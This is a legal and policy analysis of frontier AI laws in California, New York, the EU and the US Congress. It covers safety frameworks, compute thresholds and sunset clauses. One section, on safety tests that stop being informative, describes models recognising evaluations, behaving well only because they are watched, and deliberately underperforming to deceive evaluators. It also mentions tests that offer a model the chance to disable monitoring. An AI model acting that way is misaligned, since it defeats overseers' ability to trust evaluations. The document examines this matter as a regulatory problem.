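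The developer must describe what it does about outside standards and then do what it has described. Neither law requires it to adopt a particular standard or reach a particular level of safety. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), says the bill simply requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. California encourages, but does not require, disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice.

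The result depends on the developer's own wording, as these invented sentences show.

| Sentence in the framework | What the developer must then do |
|---|---|
| "We follow the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 42001." | Follow that edition, or change the framework and publish a reason |
| "We follow the latest version of NIST's framework." | Follow each new edition that NIST publishes |
| "We consider relevant standards every year." | Consider them, which gives a regulator little to check |
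| "We follow no outside standard." | Nothing more, if a court accepts this as an adequate description |

The developer therefore chooses between a static and a dynamic reference, whereas legislators make that choice in most other laws. The developer can also choose a reference so vague that it has almost no effect.

With a new technology, this approach lets developers adopt better methods as soon as they find them, and the state does not have to predict which tests will work. Published frameworks also let researchers compare companies and criticise the weaker ones. New York's legislature found that the main developers already published such documents voluntarily, but not all of them gave enough consistent information. The two laws make publication compulsory and the promises enforceable, but let the companies decide what to promise.

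### Annual reviews, reasons and penalties

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarizing its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

These rules make it harder for a developer to abandon a promise quietly. But a developer may still weaken its framework, and no official has to approve the change. The developer can also publish its reason after making the change. For example, it could drop a test on 1 March, release a model on 8 March and publish its justification on 31 March, although a careful reader of the model's report might notice the missing test sooner. A developer that changes nothing does not have to publish a reason at all, so keeping an outdated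 method requires less explanation than replacing it.

In both states the attorney general can seek a penalty if a company breaks its own framework. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original act. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest companies that the framework duty covers, which have $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. They might lose more money from bad publicity, especially if business customers rely on the framework.

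The penalties also give companies a reason to draft vaguely. It is much harder to show that a company broke a promise of "appropriate testing" than a promise to run five named tests before each release. New York partly counters this by requiring detail and by allowing a penalty for failing to publish a compliant document. How well this works depends on whether the attorney general is willing to argue that a vague framework is not compliant.

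Outside auditors could help detect broken promises, but California's legislature dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030, and New York's removed an annual audit from the original RAISE Act. California protects certain employees who report violations or catastrophic risks, which gives the state another source of information. New York's amendments removed similar protections.

### New York's revocable equivalence

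New York took more care with outside rules when it dealt with accidents. Section 1422 of the RAISE Act requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 72 hours. A federal agency might one day require similar reports, so the act lets developers avoid following two sets of rules. It works in three steps:

1. Under subdivision 8, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may formally accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its reporting rules must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" New York's, and it must aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
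2. Under subdivision 9, a developer may declare that it will follow the federal rules instead. It must send New York a copy of each report at the same time as it reports to the federal authorities. If it breaks the federal rules, it also violates the state act.
3. Under subdivision 10, the office "shall revoke" its acceptance if the federal rules no longer meet the conditions.

Suppose the office accepts a federal rule with a 72-hour deadline, and a later administration extends the deadline to 60 days. The federal rule would no longer be substantially equivalent, so the office would have to withdraw its acceptance, and developers would go back to reporting to New York within 72 hours. If the federal deadline fell to 24 hours instead, the office could maintain its acceptance, because stricter rules qualify.

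Colorado's and Texas's references to NIST have no such lower limit. A legislature could add a limit by accepting the latest edition only while a named official finds it at least as protective as an earlier edition. New editions could then raise the legal standard without lowering it below that earlier edition.

New York's version also has weaknesses. The office has no deadline for noticing a change, and the act gives outsiders no formal right to demand a revocation, whereas CALEA allows anyone to challenge a deficient wiretap standard. Until the office acts, a developer that follows the weakened federal rule still counts as compliant. "Substantially equivalent" is also open to dispute for smaller changes, such as a deadline of 96 hours. The procedure covers only incident reports, so a developer cannot use it to replace its safety framework with a federal one. Cooley notes that California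 has a similar arrangement.

### When a safety test stops being informative

A safety framework depends on evidence, much of which comes from tests. In one common type of test, the developer gives a model an invented task with an opportunity to misbehave, such as a chance to switch off monitoring software, and records what it does. The result is useful only if the model would do the same in real work. But models increasingly recognise that they are being tested, as the UK government's AI Security Institute describes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model may then behave well because of the test, which makes a good result weaker evidence than before. It is still some evidence, since recognising a test does not always change a model's behaviour.

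If a developer's framework names such a test and the developer's newest model recognises the test almost every time, the developer still keeps its promise by running it again. Several clauses of the RAISE Act might seem to require a better test.

| Clause | What the developer must do | Does it have to replace the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Annual review | Review the framework and update it "as appropriate" | Arguably, but the act does not define "appropriate" |
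| Criteria for updates | Describe any criteria that trigger an update | Only if it chose a criterion that covers weak tests |
| Outside evaluators | Describe how it uses them | No, though they may point out the problem |
| False statements | Avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk | No, but hiding the weakness becomes risky |
| Incident reports | Report some kinds of deception by a model | No, and deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count |

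The annual review comes closest, because the attorney general could argue that an update was plainly appropriate once the developer knew the test had stopped working. However, the act's civil penalties apply to missing or inadequate documents, false statements, unreported incidents and a developer's failure to follow its own framework, and this list does not expressly include a poor review. To win a penalty, the state would therefore have to show that the outdated framework did not comply with the act, or that the developer had broken a promise in it about updates.

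The rule on misleading statements is easier to apply. If a developer announced that a model had passed its safety tests but left out that the model had recognised nearly all of them, the statement could be materially misleading. The developer would not be liable if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, but that is hard to argue when it knew the fact it left out. It could comply by admitting the problem and continuing to use the test. The public would learn that the evidence was weak, but the law would not require anyone to find better evidence.

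The original RAISE Act went further by prohibiting a large developer from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. That duty did not depend on any particular test, so it would have continued to apply even if a test turned out not to work. A developer that relied on a test it knew to be useless would have had a weak defense if the state showed that the risk was unreasonable. The March 2026 amendments removed the prohibition. Its main drawback was that a company could not have been sure in advance whether a release was lawful, because there is no agreed way to measure such risks.

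New York's office could still improve matters by making rules. Section 1429 lets it consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so it could perhaps require developers to report how often a model recognises that it is being tested. The section does not clearly allow the office to require better tests. According to Cooley, California's law gives its administering agency no similar rulemaking power.

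A developer can also take on a stricter duty by promising to follow NIST's framework, a voluntary federal document under which organisations should regularly check whether their metrics are still appropriate and update them. The promise would be enforceable in both states, and the developer would find it harder to defend repeating a test that is no longer informative. It could later remove the promise if it published a reason.

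### The EU's Code for general-purpose models

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more explicit. Its safety chapter, which covers the models that pose the greatest risks, commits signatories to evaluations that are at least "state of the art". The Code defines this phrase as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, which is stricter than its usual meaning in EU law. If researchers develop an evaluation that models recognise as a test less often, a signatory cannot keep the old one just because most of its competitors do.

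The Code also addresses this weakness. Signatories must use techniques that reduce the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous skills. They must also show that test results hold outside the test. If new developments seriously undermine that evidence, and with it the case that the risks are acceptable, signatories must update their report on the model to the AI Office. Under the American laws, such a commitment would have to come from the developer's own framework.

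Even the best available test may not be good enough, however. A duty to use the state of the art then requires only the best of several poor methods, much as the EU's marking duty would if every watermark failed. The Code partly addresses this problem by also requiring signatories to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for the limits of their evaluations, so less reliable tests should lead to a wider margin, and therefore to stronger safeguards or a delayed release. The company proposes its own margin, but the AI Office can question it.

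The Code is voluntary and has no legal force in the United States. But a developer that sells in both markets may prefer to write one framework for all its models. If it published the Code's commitments as its own in California, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty if the developer broke them.

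## Training-compute thresholds and the power to change them

The safety framework duties in California and New York, and the safety chapter of the EU's Code, apply only to developers of the most advanced AI models. Legislators in all three places chose to identify these models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "systemic risk", which brings the extra safety duties. These thresholds can go out of date within a few years, so it matters who has the power to change them.

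### Why legislators count operations

Ideally, a law on dangerous AI would cover only dangerous models. But danger is very difficult to measure, and a developer can usually test what a model can do only after training it. Training compute is easier to use as a threshold. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that developers can estimate compute before training begins, that others can verify it, and that models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. A company can therefore know before it trains a model whether the law will apply.

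Compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. A small model trained on biological data might be more dangerous than a much larger one that writes advertisements. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the 10^26 threshold to American policy. It made some allowance for such differences by setting a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

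The most capable models of the time had used at most 5 × 10^25 operations in training. The order's general threshold therefore targeted models that nobody had built yet and whose abilities nobody could predict.

### A worked estimate

Engineers usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each token of training text, making a prediction takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

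Take a model with 400 billion parameters (4 × 10^11) and 15 trillion training tokens (1.5 × 10^13):

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

This model is above the EU's threshold and below the threshold in California and New York. It closely resembles a real model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, for which Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 training operations.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute | EU line (10^25) | California and New York line (10^26) |
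|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| The same model with less text | 400 billion | 4 trillion | 9.6 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| The same model with more text | 400 billion | 42 trillion | 1.01 × 10^26 | Above | Above |
| DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below | Below |

DeepSeek-V3's estimate is so low because the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from its scores. Developers have to add the compute for that stage separately.

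### How technical change erodes the measure

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that rate continued, developers could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using only 10^25 after about 27 months. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of five to fourteen months per halving, so this could take anywhere from about 17 months to nearly four years.

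In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, which it made by giving DeepSeek-V3 further training. R1 scored 79.8% on a difficult American mathematics exam, while OpenAI's o1, then among the best reasoning models, scored 79.2%. Yet training DeepSeek-V3 had taken only about a third of the compute at which the EU's presumption begins.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a more capable one, further weakens the link between compute and capability. The small model benefits from the more capable model's training without repeating it. When DeepSeek compared two ways of improving the same 32-billion-parameter model, it scored 47.0% on the exam with reinforcement learning alone and 72.6% after training on examples produced with R1.

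Developers can also improve results by using more compute when the model runs. R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, scored 71.0% with one attempt per question and 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 64 answers. The model and its training compute were the same both times. None of the thresholds discussed here counts compute used to run a model.

Large American companies have also produced better models without using more training compute. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier.

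The thresholds still have some use despite these examples. Mathematics scores are weak evidence of the ability to cause a catastrophe, and leading companies usually use efficiency gains to train even better models. The companies most likely to stay below a compute threshold are those that reach the same abilities a year or two after the leaders.

A threshold can also cover too many models. As chips become cheaper, more companies can afford to train models with 10^26 operations, and such models may no longer be unusual. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the EU's lower threshold.

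Whether the threshold should rise or fall therefore depends on the purpose of the law. If legislators want to watch the newest models because nobody yet understands them, the threshold should rise as leading developers use more compute. If they want to cover every model that can, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, it should fall as developers learn to build such models with less compute. Many definitions of a "frontier model" leave this choice open.

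### What each law counts

In the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act, the 10^26 training-compute threshold covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning (extra training that adapts a finished model), reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide to Senate Bill 53, describes the same rule in California.

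Suppose a company trains the example model with 3.6 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 7 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.06 × 10^26, so both laws apply. If the laws counted only the original run, developers could stay below the threshold by moving more of the training to later stages. This is realistic, since xAI indicated in July 2025 that it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for the original training.

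It is less clear how the thresholds apply to a company that modifies another company's model. New York defines a frontier developer partly by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". A start-up that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model would therefore probably not count, because it has used very little compute itself. The words "intends to use" cover a company that has begun a large training run but has not yet reached 10^26 operations.

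The AI Act's recitals describe training more broadly, as all computation meant to improve a model before release, including the generation of synthetic data (training material written by AI). Under a separate rule in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another's model generally takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that threshold would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

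The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. The 2026 text has no such clause, so a distilled model is covered only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations. Removing the clause spared smaller companies that distill large models, but it also removed the only part of the definition that addressed distillation, one of the main ways around a compute threshold.

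### The European Commission's two powers

The AI Act gives the Commission two ways to respond when 10^25 no longer separates the right models.

Under Article 51(3), the Commission can raise or lower the threshold for all providers by delegated act, and can add benchmarks and other indicators. The article mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for doing so.

The Commission would make the change by delegated act under Article 97. It must consult experts from the member states before adopting the act, and Parliament and the Council then have three to six months to object. Either can block the act but not amend it, Parliament by a majority of all its members and the Council by a qualified majority. The Commission has held this power since August 2024 for a renewable five-year term, and must report on its use at least nine months before the term ends.

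The Commission can also designate a single model as having systemic risk, even if its training compute was below the threshold, when its capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for this decision, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

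Designation suits a model such as R1, which combined strong results with modest training compute. The Commission could apply the extra duties to one unusually capable model without lowering the threshold for dozens of ordinary ones. But it must first learn about the model and justify designating it, and the duties do not apply in the meantime. When a model exceeds the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and it is up to the provider to argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

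The Commission had used neither power when the duties for these models began in August 2025, and it has probably not done so since.

### Recommendations in California and New York

The July 2025 draft of California's Senate Bill 53 would have let the attorney general update the threshold from 2027, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, welcomed the flexibility but observed that it would give the attorney general "a ton of power" over developers. The attorney general would also have enforced the law, and so could have decided both whom it covered and whom to sue.

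The final law moved the task to the Department of Technology, which can only advise. From January 2027 the department must review technical developments every year and recommend changes to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The legislature can ignore these recommendations, and Orrick warns that nothing guarantees the thresholds will keep up with new training methods.

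Section 1429 of the RAISE Act gives New York's office wider powers to make rules, but the office cannot change the 10^26 threshold, because the figure is in the statute itself. It can add reporting requirements and make rules "to implement" the act, which would probably let it explain how developers should estimate their compute or which modifications are material. It could not use its reporting power to reach smaller models, because section 1425 limits the whole act to frontier models. From 2028 the office must publish an annual report that may recommend changes to the act, which leaves New York in much the same position as California.

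Senate Bill 1047, the Californian proposal that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, went through two versions that were more ambitious. In May 2024 it covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024. The second test would have kept up with efficiency gains without anyone changing the compute threshold. But developers would have had to predict a model's performance before training it and compare it with models that might by then be years old.

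The final version dropped this test. It let a state agency set the compute threshold from 2027 and kept 10^26 in force until the agency acted, so a delay would not have left a gap in the law. A model also had to cost more than $100 million to train, a figure that only the legislature could change. The cost requirement would have kept the law from covering cheap models as chips improved, but it would also have excluded a dangerous model that was cheap to train. Newsom made a related objection in his veto message, that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

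### The FRONTIER Act's upward-only power

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would set an initial training-compute threshold of 10^26 and count later training much as New York does. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise this threshold by regulation, but not lower it. The Under Secretary could also raise the revenue and spending thresholds that decide which developers have the heaviest duties, and would have to review all the thresholds at least every two years and publish the conclusion. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after the final rule.

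The bill's criteria do not fit this power well. The Under Secretary must choose the level that best separates models with catastrophic risk from those without it, considering advances in "algorithmic and hardware efficiency". But more efficient algorithms let developers reach dangerous abilities with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If the Under Secretary found that models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could now help someone build a biological weapon, Congress would have to amend the law to include them.

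The restriction would let a company below the threshold plan without fearing that an official might suddenly impose federal duties on it, and would leave the decision to regulate more firms to Congress. Officials could still raise the threshold as more companies become able to afford 10^26 operations. But an administration that dislikes the law could shrink its coverage, while one that considers it too narrow could at most reverse earlier increases in the threshold. The bill would also stop states from adding new duties on catastrophic risk, so they could not easily cover the smaller models that it misses.

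The bill is more responsive to changes in testing methods. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess their safety measures. To get a licence, an organization would have to explain how its tests will keep pace with new technology, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if technical change made the organization's methods obsolete. The RAISE Act has no comparable rule to stop a developer from repeating a test that is no longer very informative.

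Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House received it on 23 July 2026 and sent it to two committees, but had taken no further action by early September. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported later that month that no AI bill approved by a committee over the summer had reached a vote of the full House. The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, although its sponsors could reintroduce it.

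| Law | Threshold | Who can change the number | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25, plus designation of single models | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Up or down |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | The legislature, with yearly advice from a department | Up or down |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | The legislature, with yearly advice from an office | Up or down |
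| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | 10^26 | An under secretary, by regulation | Up only |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26, with a minimum cost | A state agency from 2027, except for the cost | Up or down |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | The Commerce Department | Up or down |

### Should an agency set the number?

Agencies have more technical knowledge than legislators and can act faster, which is the usual argument for delegation, but both advantages are easy to exaggerate. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a federal agency needs several months to several years to propose a rule, consider public comments and publish the final version. White House review can add several more months. The FRONTIER Act would then require another 180 days. By comparison, New York's legislature replaced the RAISE Act's entire text about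 three months after the governor signed it. It could do so because the main parties had already agreed on the changes, which legislators cannot count on every time a threshold goes out of date.

An agency also needs people who understand how developers train models. The FRONTIER Act would give its new Under Secretary 180 days to write three sets of rules, covering safety frameworks, verification organisations and what counts as a significant modification, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A critical post on the forum LessWrong is titled *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. An understaffed agency might leave the threshold unchanged for years, or rely on the regulated companies for evidence.

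The main objection to delegation concerns accountability, because the threshold determines which companies the law covers and many people would expect elected representatives to decide that. The AI Act compromises by having the Commission do the technical work but letting either Parliament or the Council block the result. SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave the whole decision to the legislature, which may fail to act.

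The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* created a further difficulty for American federal agencies. Under the earlier doctrine of *Chevron* deference, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, and they give weight to an agency's view only as far as it persuades them.

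A dispute about electric motors shows the difference. Congress told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department decided that the term covered motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers argued that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. In 2011 a court found the statute ambiguous and accepted the department's definition because it was reasonable. Today a court would choose the definition it thought fitted the statute better, unless Congress had clearly left the choice to the department.

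*Loper Bright* therefore matters less where Congress expressly gives an agency the power to define a term or change a number. The FRONTIER Act expressly grants the power to raise the threshold, so a rule that did only this should be fairly safe. The decision would be a much greater obstacle if the Under Secretary tried to cover a smaller but very capable model by interpreting "frontier model" broadly. Congress would have to provide for covering such models in advance, as the EU did with designation. The decision does not bind state courts when they interpret state laws such as the RAISE Act.

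A new administration can also undo what its predecessor did. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to define which models companies had to report to the government and to update the definition regularly. The 10^26 threshold applied until the department set its own definition. The department proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. That ended the federal reporting duty, and the 10^26 threshold survived in American law only because states later wrote it into statutes. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank AEI, notes that Illinois has since joined California and New York in enacting a frontier AI law.

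A threshold in a statute is harder to abolish, but a power to adjust it is useful only if the threshold is still based on the right measure. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers based on how many millions of theoretical operations they could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon reached the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. An official who can change only the number would face the same problem if training compute stopped being a good guide to what AI models can do.

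## Sunset clauses in AI and internet law

If officials have the power to update a threshold but don't use it, the old number can stay in force for years. A rule with a sunset clause expires if nobody renews it. Letting a duty expire frees firms from it, but letting an exemption expire makes the law stricter. American regulators put an expiry date on a lenient way of obtaining parents' consent online, and the EU put one on permission to scan private messages.

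### Parental consent by e-mail

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires websites aimed at children under 13 to obtain a parent's consent before collecting a child's personal information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, writes the detailed rule. The rule's feasibility clause requires a website to make "any reasonable effort (taking into consideration available technology)" to ensure that a parent receives notice and agrees. Future of Privacy Forum's *DRAFT FPF Redline of the 2025 Final COPPA Rule* (2025), which compares the old and new wording, shows that these words are still in the rule.

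In 1999 the FTC adopted a "sliding scale" for verifying parental consent, because a website cannot tell who is typing. A site that disclosed children's information to others needed a fairly reliable method, such as a signed form or a credit card payment. A site that used the information only internally could accept an e-mail from the parent if it took one more step, such as sending a second e-mail later to confirm. A child with a spare e-mail account could defeat this method. The FTC accepted it as a stopgap because it expected better methods soon, according to its *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2005).

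| Date | FTC's decision on the e-mail method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| November 1999 | Allow it until 21 April 2002 | Reliable methods would soon be widely available and affordable |
| April 2002 | Extend it to 21 April 2005 | Public comments showed that the expected progress had not come |
| April 2005 | Extend it indefinitely | The progress still had not come |
| March 2006 | Keep the whole rule unchanged | The FTC had completed a general review |
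| December 2012 | Keep it, after proposing to abolish it | Websites still valued a cheap and simple method |
| January 2025 | Keep it and allow a similar method by text message | Text messages are another easy way to reach parents |

The first expiry date did lead the agency to review the evidence. In October 2001 the FTC (2001) proposed a two-year extension and asked the public about secure electronic methods and "infomediaries", companies that would obtain parents' consent for websites. After reading the responses, it granted three years instead. Before the second expiry date, it proposed making the method permanent and received 91 comments (FTC 2006).

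Both extensions were defensible, because if the e-mail method had lapsed with no cheap replacement, a site that only wanted to send children a newsletter would have needed signed forms or card payments, and some sites would probably have stopped serving children. But the extensions also help to explain why better methods were slow to arrive. A website that could lawfully rely on an e-mail had little reason to pay for anything better, so companies developing better methods had few customers. In 2011 the FTC proposed to abolish the e-mail method, arguing that continued reliance on it had held back more reliable ones.

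The FTC gave up that proposal in 2012, but it created a procedure through which anyone can ask it to approve a new method. It later approved one that asks questions a child would struggle to answer and another that compares a parent's face with photo identification, and in 2025 it wrote both into the rule. A site that uses the data only internally can still choose the e-mail over these better methods, under a concession that the FTC made more than 26 years ago and meant to last two years. The general clause on available technology does not raise the standard for such a site, because the rule lists the e-mail as an acceptable method.

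### Scanning private messages in the EU

The EU's ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of electronic communications. In December 2020 its rules began to cover webmail and messaging services, some of which were already scanning messages for child sexual abuse material. Regulation (EU) 2021/1232 gave these services a temporary exemption so they could continue scanning. The regulation allows scanning but does not require it, whereas UK law includes a power to order the use of accredited technology.

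The exemption was meant to last only until the EU agreed on a permanent law, and it originally ran until 3 August 2024. Negotiations on that law stalled, and in April 2024 the EU extended the exemption to 3 April 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *The Council gives the final green light to the prolongation* (2024). In December 2025 the Commission proposed a second extension, to April 2028.

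This time the Council and the Parliament disagreed about the terms. The Council supported the proposal unchanged. On 11 March 2026 the Parliament voted 458 to 103 in favour of an extension only to August 2027, and it also wanted to narrow the scanning, according to its press release *Child sexual abuse online*. Talks failed five days later. A spokesperson quoted in Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026) blamed the Parliament's insistence on changing the scope. On 26 March the Parliament rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228, and the exemption lapsed after 3 April.

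The Council and a large majority of the Parliament had wanted some form of exemption to continue, but it lapsed on its expiry date. Freshfields' *An uncertain path forward* (2026) warned that providers had lost their legal protection for a practice that had been standard for many years. Europol, the EU's police agency, feared that investigations would slow sharply.

The Council then sent the proposal back to the Parliament for a second reading. In March a simple majority of those voting had been enough to reject the extension, but at second reading opponents needed an absolute majority of all members, which was 360 votes. European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive* records that on 9 July, 314 members voted to reject the Council's text and 276 voted to keep it. The attempt to reject it failed because it fell short of the absolute majority.

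EDRi's *The "Chat Control 1.0" saga* (2026), an account by a network of digital rights groups that opposed the exemption, counts 112 members who did not vote. EDRi objects that the procedure in effect treated them as supporters, and that the vote was held at the last session before the summer break, when many members are usually away. Opponents did win one important change when the Parliament found enough votes to exclude messages protected by end-to-end encryption, which EDRi reads as also ruling out scanning on the user's device. An amendment to forbid scanning for grooming, in which adults solicit children, failed with 346 votes.

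The Council accepted the amended text on 23 July. France called the wording on encryption "very broad" but agreed to it so that alerts could resume, according to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3755/26* (2026). The exemption returned on 31 July, after a gap of almost four months, and now runs until 3 April 2028.

### What the required reports measured

The regulation requires the Commission to report on whether the exemption is proportionate and whether the technology is becoming more accurate. The Commission published its first report in December 2023, a few weeks after proposing the first extension. It published the second, *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), in November 2025.

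Five companies supplied data. Most scanning uses "hash matching", a form of fingerprinting that finds copies of known abuse images. Google and Yubo, a social app for young people, also used AI to look for new abuse images, and Yubo looked for grooming. The companies calculated their error rates so differently that nobody can compare the rates.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What the company counted as an error |
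|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | A hash match that a human reviewer did not confirm |
| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | A removed item or penalised account that Meta restored |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | A case flagged as grooming on which moderators took no action |
| LinkedIn | 0% | 0% | A restricted account that LinkedIn restored after an appeal |
| Microsoft | No rate | No rate | The data were insufficient |

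Meta's figure looks better than Google's but measures something else. If Meta wrongly removed a photograph and the user never appealed, the figure would probably not include the mistake. LinkedIn's 0% is even less informative, because the company identified only three abuse images in two years.

The report also gives an estimate, based on testing, that PhotoDNA, the most widely used hash-matching tool, makes a false match no more than once in 50 billion. This applies only to known images. For new images, the report cites a developer's claim that its software can reach 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". These are different measures, and a legislator deciding whether to allow such software on private messages needs to know both. Precision of 99% means that one in 100 flagged images is innocent, while a false positive rate of 0.1% means that the software flags one in 1,000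 innocent images, or a million in every billion.

The data from governments were no better. Portugal did not say how many reports it received, and Spain supplied no figures for 2023 or 2024. Greece said it received 123 reports in 2024, while the American clearing house that collects companies' reports counted 16,737 concerning Greece. The Commission could not give a reliable total for children identified or offenders convicted. It had described similar gaps in its first report. It adopted a standard reporting form only in November 2024, and the companies did not use it for that year, saying it had come too late.

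The Commission concluded that the data were "insufficient to provide a definitive answer" on proportionality, but found no indication that the exemption was disproportionate. It also pointed out that thousands of children had been identified and millions of images removed. In *Chat control evaluation report*, Patrick Breyer, a former member of the Parliament, objects that such a report cannot justify making the exemption permanent. He is right about the evidence, since a lack of data does not show whether a measure is proportionate, but the children identified are a serious reason not to end scanning abruptly.

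Reports concerning the EU from chat, messaging and e-mail services fell from about 1.02 million in 2022 to 344,000 in 2024. The clearing house attributes a global fall in reports partly to the spread of end-to-end encryption. The exemption therefore covers a shrinking share of the problem, and the exclusion of encrypted messages in 2026 confirmed that limit in law.

### Utah's repeal date

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect on 1 May 2024 and was due to expire on 1 May 2025. It created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs a programme for studying AI and can temporarily relax rules for companies that test it. The same bill required people in licensed occupations, such as accountants and nurses, to disclose when a client was dealing with generative AI.

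In 2025 the legislature moved the repeal date to 1 July 2027. LegiPlex's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025), a record of the bill's progress, shows that a senator introduced the extension on 24 February and that both houses had passed it by 7 March. Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025), the text of the extension, gives 7 May as its normal starting date, six days after the act would have expired. To avoid that gap, the drafters let the extension start on the governor's signature if two-thirds of each house approved it.

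A second law, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025), narrowed the duty to disclose the use of AI. Licensed professionals now have to disclose it unprompted only in "high-risk" interactions, such as those that collect health data or give legal, financial or medical advice on which someone might base an important decision. Other businesses must disclose their use of AI only if a customer clearly asks. A business has a safe harbour if its chatbot identifies itself as AI at the start of the conversation and throughout.

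Utah has a formal procedure for reviewing laws before they expire. Under Utah Code's *Title 63I Oversight*, a committee can examine whether a law has met its objectives and how its end would affect the public. The procedure does not cover the AI act, which appears in a separate list of expiry dates, Utah Code's *Repeal Dates by Title Act*. The procedure would hardly have worked for a one-year law anyway, because a review must begin at least a year before the expiry date, so a review of this act would have had to begin by the day it took effect. The AI office reports to a legislative committee every November, but its first report could have covered only about seven months.

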